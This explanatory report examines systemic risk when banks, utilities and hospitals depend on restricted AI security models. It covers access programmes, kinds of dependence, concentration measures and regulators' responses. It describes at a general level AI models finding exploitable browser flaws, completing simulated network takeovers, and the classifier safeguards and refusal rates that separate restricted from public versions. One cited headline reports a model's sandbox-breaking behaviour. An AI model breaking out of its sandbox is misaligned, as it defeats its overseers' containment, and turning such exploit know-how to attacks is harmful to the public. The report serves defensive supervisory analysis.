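# Systemic risk when critical infrastructure depends on a restricted, privately held AI model

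## Restricted AI models and how infrastructure firms came to rely on them

A restricted AI model is one that its developer supplies only to organisations it has chosen or vetted. Supervisors had to start thinking about such models in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and kept it off public sale. Anthropic gave it to about fifty organisations that build or run widely used software, including a large bank. OpenAI opened its own restricted programme the same spring. By the end of the year, organisations in banking, electricity, water, health care and telecoms could use these models to search their own systems for flaws. The two companies set the terms of access, and a government could override those terms.

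These sectors are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure would seriously harm the public. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads or strikes many firms at once, so that the whole system stops providing essential services. One bank losing a security tool mostly affects that bank, but hundreds of banks and the software makers that supply them losing the same tool on the same day raises systemic risk.

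### Why one model serves attackers and defenders

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model close to the limit of what AI can do at the time. Current ones write computer programs, run them, read the result and try again, for hours if necessary. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, examined a narrower group in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). These are advanced general-purpose models that can make a material difference to attack or defence in computer networks. According to the ESRB, developers had trained these models to write good code, and the models became good at finding mistakes in other people's code as a by-product.

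Some of those mistakes are zero-days, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. To find one, attackers and defenders both read the code, guess where it mishandles some input, and build an input that makes it fail. The defender then drafts a fix, while the attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders also write exploits, to learn whether a suspected flaw is real and how urgently it needs repair.

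OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model found that V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. A program that used this number as a position in a list could then read and overwrite memory belonging to other objects. The model also found a second flaw that offered a way out of the sandbox V8 uses to isolate its memory. OpenAI reported the findings to Google, which fixed the bug. Someone else with the same two findings could have begun an attack on Chrome's users.

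The ESRB cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, to show how fast this ability has grown. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human operator an estimated 20 hours. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average. By July 2026, the newest models could complete all 32 steps.

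The ESRB expects that, in the short to medium term, attackers will gain more than defenders from AI models that find software vulnerabilities, mainly because defenders have to fix a vulnerability once it is found. Unlike an attacker, a bank has to test a patch before applying it to a payment system, and may first have to wait for a vendor to write it. Banks also often run old systems that were not designed with security in mind.

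### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to organisations it admitted through an access programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The list price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Participants could use the model directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so a bank that used it through one of those clouds relied on both Anthropic and the cloud provider.

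The programme expanded on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries were to join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. The new group better represented power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which had little presence in the first group. Many of the new organisations were vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, depend on.

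A successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic's own estimate was that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by this criterion is a sensible way to direct protection to where it matters most. It also means that the organisations now relying on the model are those whose failure would have the widest effects.

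Anthropic said in June that it was restricting the model because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. It expected the restriction to provide only a little extra time, since many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Governments and firms outside the programme objected to who was in it.

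### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, had tiered access from the start. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes three tiers. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use it with looser safeguards for tasks such as code review and malware analysis. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, was for specialists in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

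The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 22 June, again for a limited group. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) recommends that most defenders start with the ordinary model with looser safeguards. It also announces a second route into the programme, through which security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM could build GPT-5.5 into their products without giving customers direct access to the model. A hospital that buys its security monitoring from such a company may therefore depend on a restricted programme it never applied to join.

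On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers general-purpose models with relaxed safeguards, and Daybreak Red covers models trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Applicants to either tier must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal attestations. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

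### One model in two versions

Mythos Preview had no public counterpart. Its successor did. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. (A US government order three days later led Anthropic to suspend both, and access returned in stages from 26 June.)

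The most important safeguard here is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the conversation and block requests that look like harmful security work. Anthropic tuned them to block too much rather than too little. A request to Fable 5 had to look very clearly safe to get through, and the classifiers blocked many legitimate ones. After the June suspension, an older model answered the blocked requests.

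OpenAI's versions differ in the screening around the model and in how strongly the model itself is trained to refuse. Daybreak Blue lifts the screening but leaves the model's training unchanged. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in Daybreak Red, was trained further to refuse less. In an internal OpenAI test of requests for exploit chains, login bypasses and similar tasks, the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests. The same model completed 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

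Much of that gap comes from refusals rather than a lack of skill. OpenAI also tested how well its models find and report flaws without detailed instructions. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on that test, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. A water utility that wants its code checked may lose little by staying with Daybreak Blue, but Blue would be of little use to a team that has to prove a flaw is exploitable.

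The pattern held with OpenAI's next generation, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI released it about a month later, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes within a scope that the researcher sets. OpenAI rates this version "Critical", the top of its cyber risk scale. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, with the rest of that tier to follow in the following weeks.

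### What was still restricted in December 2026

Between April and December, Anthropic loosened its restrictions from withholding a whole model to withholding permission to do certain kinds of work with one. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes what Fable 5.2 blocks, chiefly penetration testing and exploit writing.

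That permission comes through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic reorganised into three tiers on 6 October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms as of the start of December.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
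| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Defense Access requires little beyond proof of identity, multi-factor login and access keys that change weekly, though the login rules tighten on 15 December. The two higher tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for it. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* moves existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at every level, at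 any time and in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Some customers can use the restricted model without joining the programme. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced the model's addition to Claude Security, a product that scans code, and Claude Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 there without passing verification. Access has also spread to other organisations. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that an email provider in Jaipur announced its admission in November. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud.

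### Two kinds of dependence

Suppose a bank uses one AI model to screen payments for fraud and another to scan its code for flaws. The bank relies on an AI supplier in both cases, but the two kinds of reliance fail in very different ways.

The payment screen is an example of operational dependence, which means relying on a model that runs inside a firm's own services or processes. If the model stops, payments queue up or go through unchecked, and customers notice the same day. The code scanner is an example of defensive dependence, which means relying on a model to find and fix security flaws as fast as attackers can find them. If the bank loses access to the scanner, payments still clear and nothing visibly changes, but flaws the scanner would have caught stay in the code. How much damage this does depends on the tools attackers have. As long as no attacker has a comparable model, the bank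 can fall back on its old methods for a while, which is why Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months matters so much.

The bank also has more suppliers to choose from for screening payments, since ordinary public models can do this without any hacking ability. Very few developers offer models for the most permissive security work in 2026, and in July the ESRB knew of only two that had announced such models.

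Reliance on restricted models for defence also grows quietly because they save so much labour. According to unwire.hk, the consultancy Booz Allen, a Glasswing participant, told Anthropic that one analyst using Mythos Preview had reviewed eight live systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Work on that scale had previously taken a larger team several months. These are Booz Allen's own figures, but a manager who believes them is likely to shrink the team. Subsidies also increase reliance. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, giving priority to water and electricity operators, local governments and community banks, and wants recipients to use the access within six months of September. Unless OpenAI renews the offer, a small water company will have to pay for the tool or stop using it after about March 2027.

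Most official concern in 2026 is about defensive dependence. The ESRB's note is mostly about the shrinking time for patching, the capacity of defenders and the small number of AI providers. It includes only a short paragraph on where banks run AI inside their own processes. India's securities regulator, SEBI, likewise set up a task force in May to examine the security risks of tools like Mythos.

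The rules available to supervisors predate these models and developed around suppliers such as cloud companies. They center on critical third parties, which are suppliers that financial authorities have formally designated for direct oversight because many firms rely on them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk and lets EU authorities designate and oversee such suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the major economies, monitors the global financial system and recommends common standards.

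### Timeline, April to December 2026

- **Early April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, with roughly 50 partners.
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- **22 June:** OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders through Daybreak.
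- **10 August:** OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue and Red and introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- **6 October:** Anthropic opens its three-tier Cyber Verification Program.
- **5 November:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers.
- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to verified users.

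## How reliance on one model can spread harm, and how to measure it

Supervisors usually examine one bank at a time, asking how likely it is to lose a supplier and how badly the loss would hurt it. When many banks share a supplier, the main danger is that they all lose it at once. Supervisors can miss this danger if the risk to each bank looks low on its own.

Take ten banks, each with a 1% chance in any year of losing the AI tool it uses to find security flaws. Between them they can expect 0.1 losses a year, whoever supplies the tools. If every bank has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that exactly k banks lose their tools in the same year is

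C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k banks out of ten. Adding the results for five to ten banks gives about 2.4 in 100 million. If all ten banks use one supplier, its failure takes the tool away from every bank, so five or more lose it 1% of the time. That is roughly 400,000 times as often, although the expected number of losses is still 0.1.

Each bank's risk is 1% in both cases, and the difference is visible only across all ten banks. A bank therefore has little reason to avoid a supplier that its competitors already use.

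### Many firms lose the same supplier

The 1% is an illustration, since restricted models are too new for anyone to estimate the real figure. Anthropic's customers have already experienced one shared loss, when they all lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order in June 2026. Access began to return about two weeks later.

When banks share an operational dependence on a model, losing it disrupts services at all of them at once. With defensive dependence, the harm comes later, through flaws the model would have caught. Since banks run much of the same software, one such flaw can let an attacker into many of them.

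In June, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) that AI threatens financial stability mainly by increasing the speed and reach of familiar attacks. They treat reliance on a few AI and cloud suppliers as a separate risk from reliance on the same software, because a supplier can become a single point of failure. They cite the February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services and a 2023 problem in the Bank of England's payment system as evidence that technical failures can reach markets, though neither incident involved an AI supplier.

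Evidence about AI itself comes from trading. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. So losing a popular model can change behaviour across a whole market at once, though these changes are far less serious than a failure of essential services.

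The theoretical work goes further than the data. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a population of AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) that all run on one underlying model. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They prove that the average loss per agent in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents are added. The bank example shows why. If a thousand banks use separate suppliers, about ten lose their tools in a typical year, and twenty or more do so less than once in 200 years. If they all use the same supplier, all thousand lose their tools in one year out of a hundred.

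Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker who targets the shared model itself. If the attacker's reward grows with every user while the cost of the attack stays the same, popularity makes the model a better target. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that only limiting shared dependence in advance can. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the theory to real data for future work. The theory also fits a code scanner less well than agents that move money, because losing a scanner does no direct damage.

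### Firms without access

A bank in the access programmes may have found and fixed flaws that remain in the code of banks outside them. Attackers have good reason to choose the easier target. Once inside, they may use payment connections, shared suppliers or stolen login details to reach other firms and harm even well-defended banks.

The ESRB expects the gap to hurt smaller institutions most, because some costs of defence, such as software licences and specialist staff, do not shrink with the size of the bank. Adrian and colleagues see a similar gap between countries. Banks in poorer countries run the same global software, but they often have fewer staff to install patches. They also depend more on small local vendors, who take longer to write patches.

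When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a web browser or an operating system, the fix also protects everyone else who installs it, including banks that never had access to the model. Outsiders are therefore at the greatest disadvantage where patches arrive late and in code that few others use, such as a bank's own payment software. But a firm that finds a flaw in shared code pays for the search while others share the benefit. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, argue that firms left to themselves will therefore search and disclose too little. They want authorities to coordinate scanning and the sharing of results.

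The ESRB describes three ways attacks using frontier models could harm the EU financial system, but gives no probability for any of them.

In the mildest scenario, criminal groups obtain capable models and rob smaller banks, other financial firms and crypto companies. One bank fails and goes into resolution, the official procedure for dealing with failing banks. Customers of other small banks, including banks that nobody has attacked, lose confidence and move their deposits to large ones. Rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which speeds up the outflow.

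In the next scenario, foreign intelligence services use frontier models to break into the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months, and remain undetected. Payments keep running, but over the years EU banks lose business to foreign competitors who know their plans.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems all at once and spreads false information to frighten the public. It also leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join in. This is the only scenario in which the ESRB describes the result as systemic.

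In all three scenarios, EU institutions lack approved access to comparable models, or the authorities fail to obtain it. None begins with banks losing a tool they rely on, so the scenarios are useful for thinking about exclusion but much less useful for thinking about sudden withdrawal. Access has widened since the ESRB wrote them, so their shared starting point is less accurate in December 2026 than it was in the spring.

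### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model finds 90 of the 100 serious flaws in a piece of payment software. An equally good tool with unrelated weaknesses would catch about nine of the remaining ten, but running the first model again at another bank might catch none. If every bank that uses the software scans it with the same model, up to ten flaws remain at all of them, and an attacker with a different model may find those flaws. Managers may also cut back on other kinds of testing after a clean scan.

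This is the least documented of the dangers. Adrian and colleagues include widely used models among the possible causes of common-mode failure, in which many firms fail in the same way for the same reason. Neither they nor the ESRB nor the BIS paper measures how much different models' blind spots overlap.

A tester could fairly easily measure how often two models miss the same flaws by running both on code with known flaws and comparing the results. If each model misses 10% and their misses are unrelated, about 1% of the flaws should get past both. If 6% get past both, a bank gains much less from using two models than it might think.

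Research on trading offers a rough comparison. In Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, each AI-driven investor sees the true value of an asset plus two errors, one common to all AI systems and one of its own:

signal = true value + ρ × common error + √(1 − ρ²) × own error

The number ρ runs from 0, when the investors' errors are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. Averaging over many investors cancels their individual errors but leaves the error they share. Meng and Chen estimate ρ at about 0.6. If the two kinds of error are equally large, 36% of the variance (0.6²) remains no matter how many investors there are.

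The paper calculates that this common error, together with the effect of AI predictions on prices, makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. It estimates the share of investors using AI from how similar the holdings of US fund managers became between 2013 and 2024, but holdings can converge for other reasons. The result is also about trading, so a bank can use it to think about shared errors in code scanning but not to estimate how large they are.

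### Less time to fix flaws

The remediation window is the time defenders have to fix a flaw between its discovery and its likely exploitation. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the software maker up to 90 days before they publish it. After publication, attackers have usually needed more time to turn the description into a working attack. The ESRB says the newest models can reportedly shorten the whole sequence to well under a day.

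A patch can help attackers find the flaw it fixes, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which lines the vendor changed. If an attacker's model takes one day to build an exploit from the patch and a bank takes five days to test the patch, the bank is open to attack for four days even if it has not been careless.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack on a company network uses about 100 million tokens, which would have cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. At the December price of Mythos 5.2, the same number of tokens would cost about $1,600 to $3,200. These are costs per attempt, and a successful attack costs more because not every attempt works. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which Aldasoro and colleagues cite, both Mythos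 Preview and GPT-5.5 took over the simulated network in only some of their attempts. The cheapest models would probably fail more often.

The number of known flaws is also rising. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new critical flaws a day in the US government's vulnerability database in 2018–21 and ten a day in 2022–25. From 1 April to 18 May 2026, there were almost 20 a day. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute some of the long-term increase to more software and more people looking for flaws. These figures count discoveries rather than attacks, and when the maker of Firefox finds and fixes a flaw before attackers do, it protects users who update quickly.

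There is less data on attackers. Adrian and colleagues show that the average time between the publication of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reports that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% less than a year earlier. Both trends began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though restricted models may speed them up.

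### Outages from rushed patches

More flaws mean more patches, and any patch can break something. Suppose each one has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 100 patches a year then has about a 10% chance of at least one outage. If the number rises sixfold, as it did for Firefox, the chance rises to about 45%, even if the bank tests each patch as carefully as before. Skipping tests to save time raises the risk further. When hundreds of banks install the same faulty patch on the same day, they have outages at the same time.

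In the best-known outage of this kind, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled computers around the world in July 2024. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. The outage shows how widely one supplier's mistake can spread. But the update was not a rushed repair of a newly found flaw, so the case can't tell us how often AI-driven patching will cause such outages.

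According to the ESRB, a bank with more serious software flaws than it can handle can patch fast and risk an outage, or test first and leave known flaws open. It can also fix the worst flaws first, although AI models can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. Supervisors' rules for testing changes to critical systems limit how fast a bank can patch. No one has yet published a count of outages caused by patches for flaws that AI models found, which would be the most useful evidence on this trade-off.

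### Registers and indicators

To measure dependence, a supervisor first needs to know which firms use which models. In the EU, the best starting point is the register of information, in which DORA requires many financial firms to list their arrangements with technology suppliers. A supervisor can combine these registers to count how many banks name Anthropic or OpenAI as a supplier.

The ESRB points to two gaps in the registers that DORA requires of financial firms. Some firms are exempt, so the combined data is incomplete, and the registers may not capture open-source components or suppliers further down the chain. For example, a bank whose security monitoring runs on GPT-5.5 may list the security company but not OpenAI. Hospitals and power companies fall outside the registers because DORA covers only finance.

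In October 2025, six months before Project Glasswing, the FSB proposed indicators for AI in general that supervisors could collect through surveys, incident reports or public data. The indicators fit operational dependence better than defensive dependence.

| FSB indicator | Use for a restricted model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers | Shows overall reliance | Gives a chatbot the same weight as a code scanner |
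| Reports of serious incidents at AI suppliers | Show how often reliance causes trouble | Losing a scanner may cause no visible incident |
| Registers of critical AI services and their suppliers | Show which firms rely on whom | A firm may not class a security tool as critical |
| Number of critical AI services that rest on one supplier or closely connected ones | Shows concentration | Requires knowledge of who supplies the suppliers |
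| Number of systemically important firms that use outside AI in critical operations | Shows possible scale | Leaves out small software makers with many customers |
| Relative cost and performance of widely used AI services | Helps find substitutes | Public rankings may not reflect security work |
| Number of firms that use each pre-trained model | Shows where firms may share errors | Firms may not know which model is inside a product |

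The FSB intended the last indicator for trading, where similar models may lead firms to buy and sell together. It works equally well for shared blind spots.

Few authorities collect such data in a form that allows comparison. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most supervisory surveys and reports on AI were irregular, and most were voluntary. Only a few asked firms how critical their AI applications were.

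### A concentration index

Once a supervisor knows each supplier's share of a market, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index turns the shares into one number. It squares each share and adds the results. If three suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market, the index is

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

The index would be 1 with a single supplier and 0.1 with ten equal suppliers. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same index, here about 2.2. This market has three suppliers, but it is about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers.

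A lower index does not always mean a lower chance of serious harm. If the ten banks from the earlier example split evenly between two suppliers, the index falls from 1 to 0.5. The chance that all ten lose their tools falls from 1% to 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least five lose them rises from 1% to about 2%, because a failure at either supplier now affects five banks. Whether two suppliers are safer than one therefore depends on how many banks can lose their tools before customers suffer, and a supervisor should decide that number before looking at the index.

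Indirect suppliers can distort the result even more. Suppose the supplier with 10% of the market builds its product on the model of the supplier with 60%. The true shares are then 70% and 30%, and the index is 0.58. If the supplier with 30% does the same, the whole market depends on one model and the index is 1, but an index calculated from the contracts is still 0.46. Several developers may also run their models in the same company's data centres, so a separate index is needed for cloud suppliers.

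The index also treats all users alike unless the supervisor weights them, even though one clearing house that every bank needs can matter more than a hundred small lenders. In addition, the index does not measure how quickly a bank could change supplier.

### A substitutability test

Substitutability is how quickly and fully a firm could replace a supplier. A contract with a second supplier is weak evidence of substitutability, because the firm may use each supplier for different work. The firm will learn more by doing the same work without the restricted model for a trial period.

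For a code scanner, the bank could take 40 serious flaws it has already fixed, put them back into a test copy of its software, and ask the restricted model and a possible replacement to find them. It should choose unpublished flaws, since either model may have been trained on published ones. If the restricted model finds 32 and the replacement finds 24, switching would preserve 75% of the bank's ability to find flaws. If approval, contracts and installation take three weeks, the bank would have no AI scanning during that time. It can compare those three weeks with the time attackers would need.

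The test should cover each kind of work separately. A public model may replace a restricted one for reviewing code but still refuse almost every request to prove that a flaw is exploitable, as OpenAI's tests showed. Other suppliers of restricted models also vet applicants, so a bank that waits until an emergency to apply may find that vetting takes longer than the technical switch.

Published benchmarks cannot replace such a test. Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a common benchmark of hacking skill, and Adrian and colleagues warn that a benchmark stops being informative once models reach the top score. A good result for one bank also does not guarantee that all banks could switch at once. If hundreds apply to the same rival on the same day, it may lack the computing power or staff to take them on.

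Results can also get worse over time. In Meng and Chen's model, investors who rely on AI gradually lose their own skill, which makes it harder to stop using AI than it was to start. The same could happen to a bank that cuts its security team because an AI model does the work faster, so it should repeat the test every year with its remaining staff.

### What the Cambridge survey found

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is the largest recent attempt to find out which AI suppliers the financial industry uses. Working with partners including the BIS, the IMF and the World Bank, the centre surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026, which together operate in 151 jurisdictions. They included 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 sellers of AI products, and 130 central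 banks and other financial authorities.

OpenAI was the most common supplier of general-purpose models. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) puts its share among all respondents at 69%. Among financial firms, 76% used OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Among the authorities, 48% used OpenAI and 24% used no general-purpose model.

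These percentages cannot be used to calculate the concentration index. The four figures for financial firms add up to 183%, because many firms use more than one supplier. The figures also do not show how a firm divides its work among suppliers, or whether one supplier could replace another. The data end three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they describe ordinary AI use. For example, a bank that writes customer letters with ChatGPT counts as an OpenAI user, although it could probably switch suppliers with little trouble.

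The sample has limits too. Participation was voluntary, and the centre recruited respondents through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn, so firms with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer. More than a third of the financial firms had 50 or fewer employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. The survey gives each firm equal weight, although one of the largest banks may matter more to the financial system than dozens of the small firms.

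Only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on how the industry uses AI, according to Global News, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. In the FSB's survey, a large majority of respondents collected such data. The results probably differ because the FSB asked its own members, which are mostly authorities in large economies, while 61% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey came from emerging and developing economies. The supervisors who know least about their banks' AI suppliers may therefore work in the countries that Adrian and colleagues consider most at risk.

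In the Cambridge survey, 43% of authorities worried about concentration, compared with 28% of financial firms. This gap fits the ten-bank example, where the danger comes from what all the banks do together, so an authority has more reason to notice it than any single bank does.

### Will dependence end when rivals catch up?

Some of this concern may be temporary, because a bank that loses access to one model can move to another if other developers soon offer equally good ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only weeks after Mythos Preview, and Aldasoro and colleagues report that it did slightly better on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, solving 71.4% of them compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. With open models, which anyone can download and run, banks would not depend on suppliers' decisions at all. The institute estimated in July 2026 that models behind the frontier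 trail it by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

On that estimate, a follower in early December could do what the best models could do between May and August, so it should be able to replace Mythos Preview, which dates from April. The objection is therefore right about any particular model.

By December, however, Mythos Preview was no longer the best restricted model, and each new release reopens the gap with followers. A bank that always uses the newest restricted model will lose several months of progress if it has to fall back on a follower.

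How much those months matter depends on attackers, who can download open models too. Suppose attackers are five months behind the restricted models and a bank needs two months to get a flaw fixed. With access to a restricted model, the bank can find a flaw as soon as a new model makes that possible and fix it three months before attackers can find it. Without access, the bank has to wait for an open model that attackers get at the same time, so it is exposed for the two months the fix takes. This calculation assumes that nobody steals a restricted model, gets around its safeguards or secretly builds an equal one. Any of these would shrink the bank's lead even while it has access.

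The gap will matter less if defenders start to run out of serious flaws to find. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the rise in security fixes will last or fade as old flaws disappear. Developers could help settle this by running each new model on code that the previous one has checked and publishing how many serious flaws it finds. If the number falls with each release, banks could do without the newest model for a few months with little added risk.

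## What financial regulators ask of banks and other firms

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which cites people familiar with the meeting. The two officials invited the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend.

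Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could harm the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about systemic risk and that the meeting was unrelated to the government's dispute with Anthropic. Three days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks the same day.

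Over the next five months, authorities in many countries wrote to banks or gave speeches about the threat. In September, *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) compared the responses in 11 jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the BIS that supports supervisors. It found that authorities had generally told firms to apply the existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience faster and more thoroughly, rather than writing new cyber rules for AI. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep essential services running, or restore them, when something fails.

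### Letters, bulletins and task forces

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Does it bind firms? | What it asks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Meeting with bank chiefs, 7 April | No | Know the threat and protect systems | None |
| OSFI (Canada) | Bulletin, April | No, but it refers to existing guidelines | Faster patching, an inventory, containment, tested recovery | None |
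| Bank of England, FCA and Treasury (UK) | Joint statement, 15 May | Adds no duties to existing rules | Informed boards, faster repair at scale, control of suppliers, quick recovery | None |
| HKMA (Hong Kong) | Circular, 2 June | Adds no new rule | Review defences against attacks at machine speed, improve recovery | None reported |
| ECB (euro area) | Letter to bank chiefs, 7 July | Rests on DORA, which is binding | An action plan with measures, staff and dates | 31 October |
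| MAS (Singapore) | Task force with the banks' association, 28 July | No | Share information and develop guidance | None reported |

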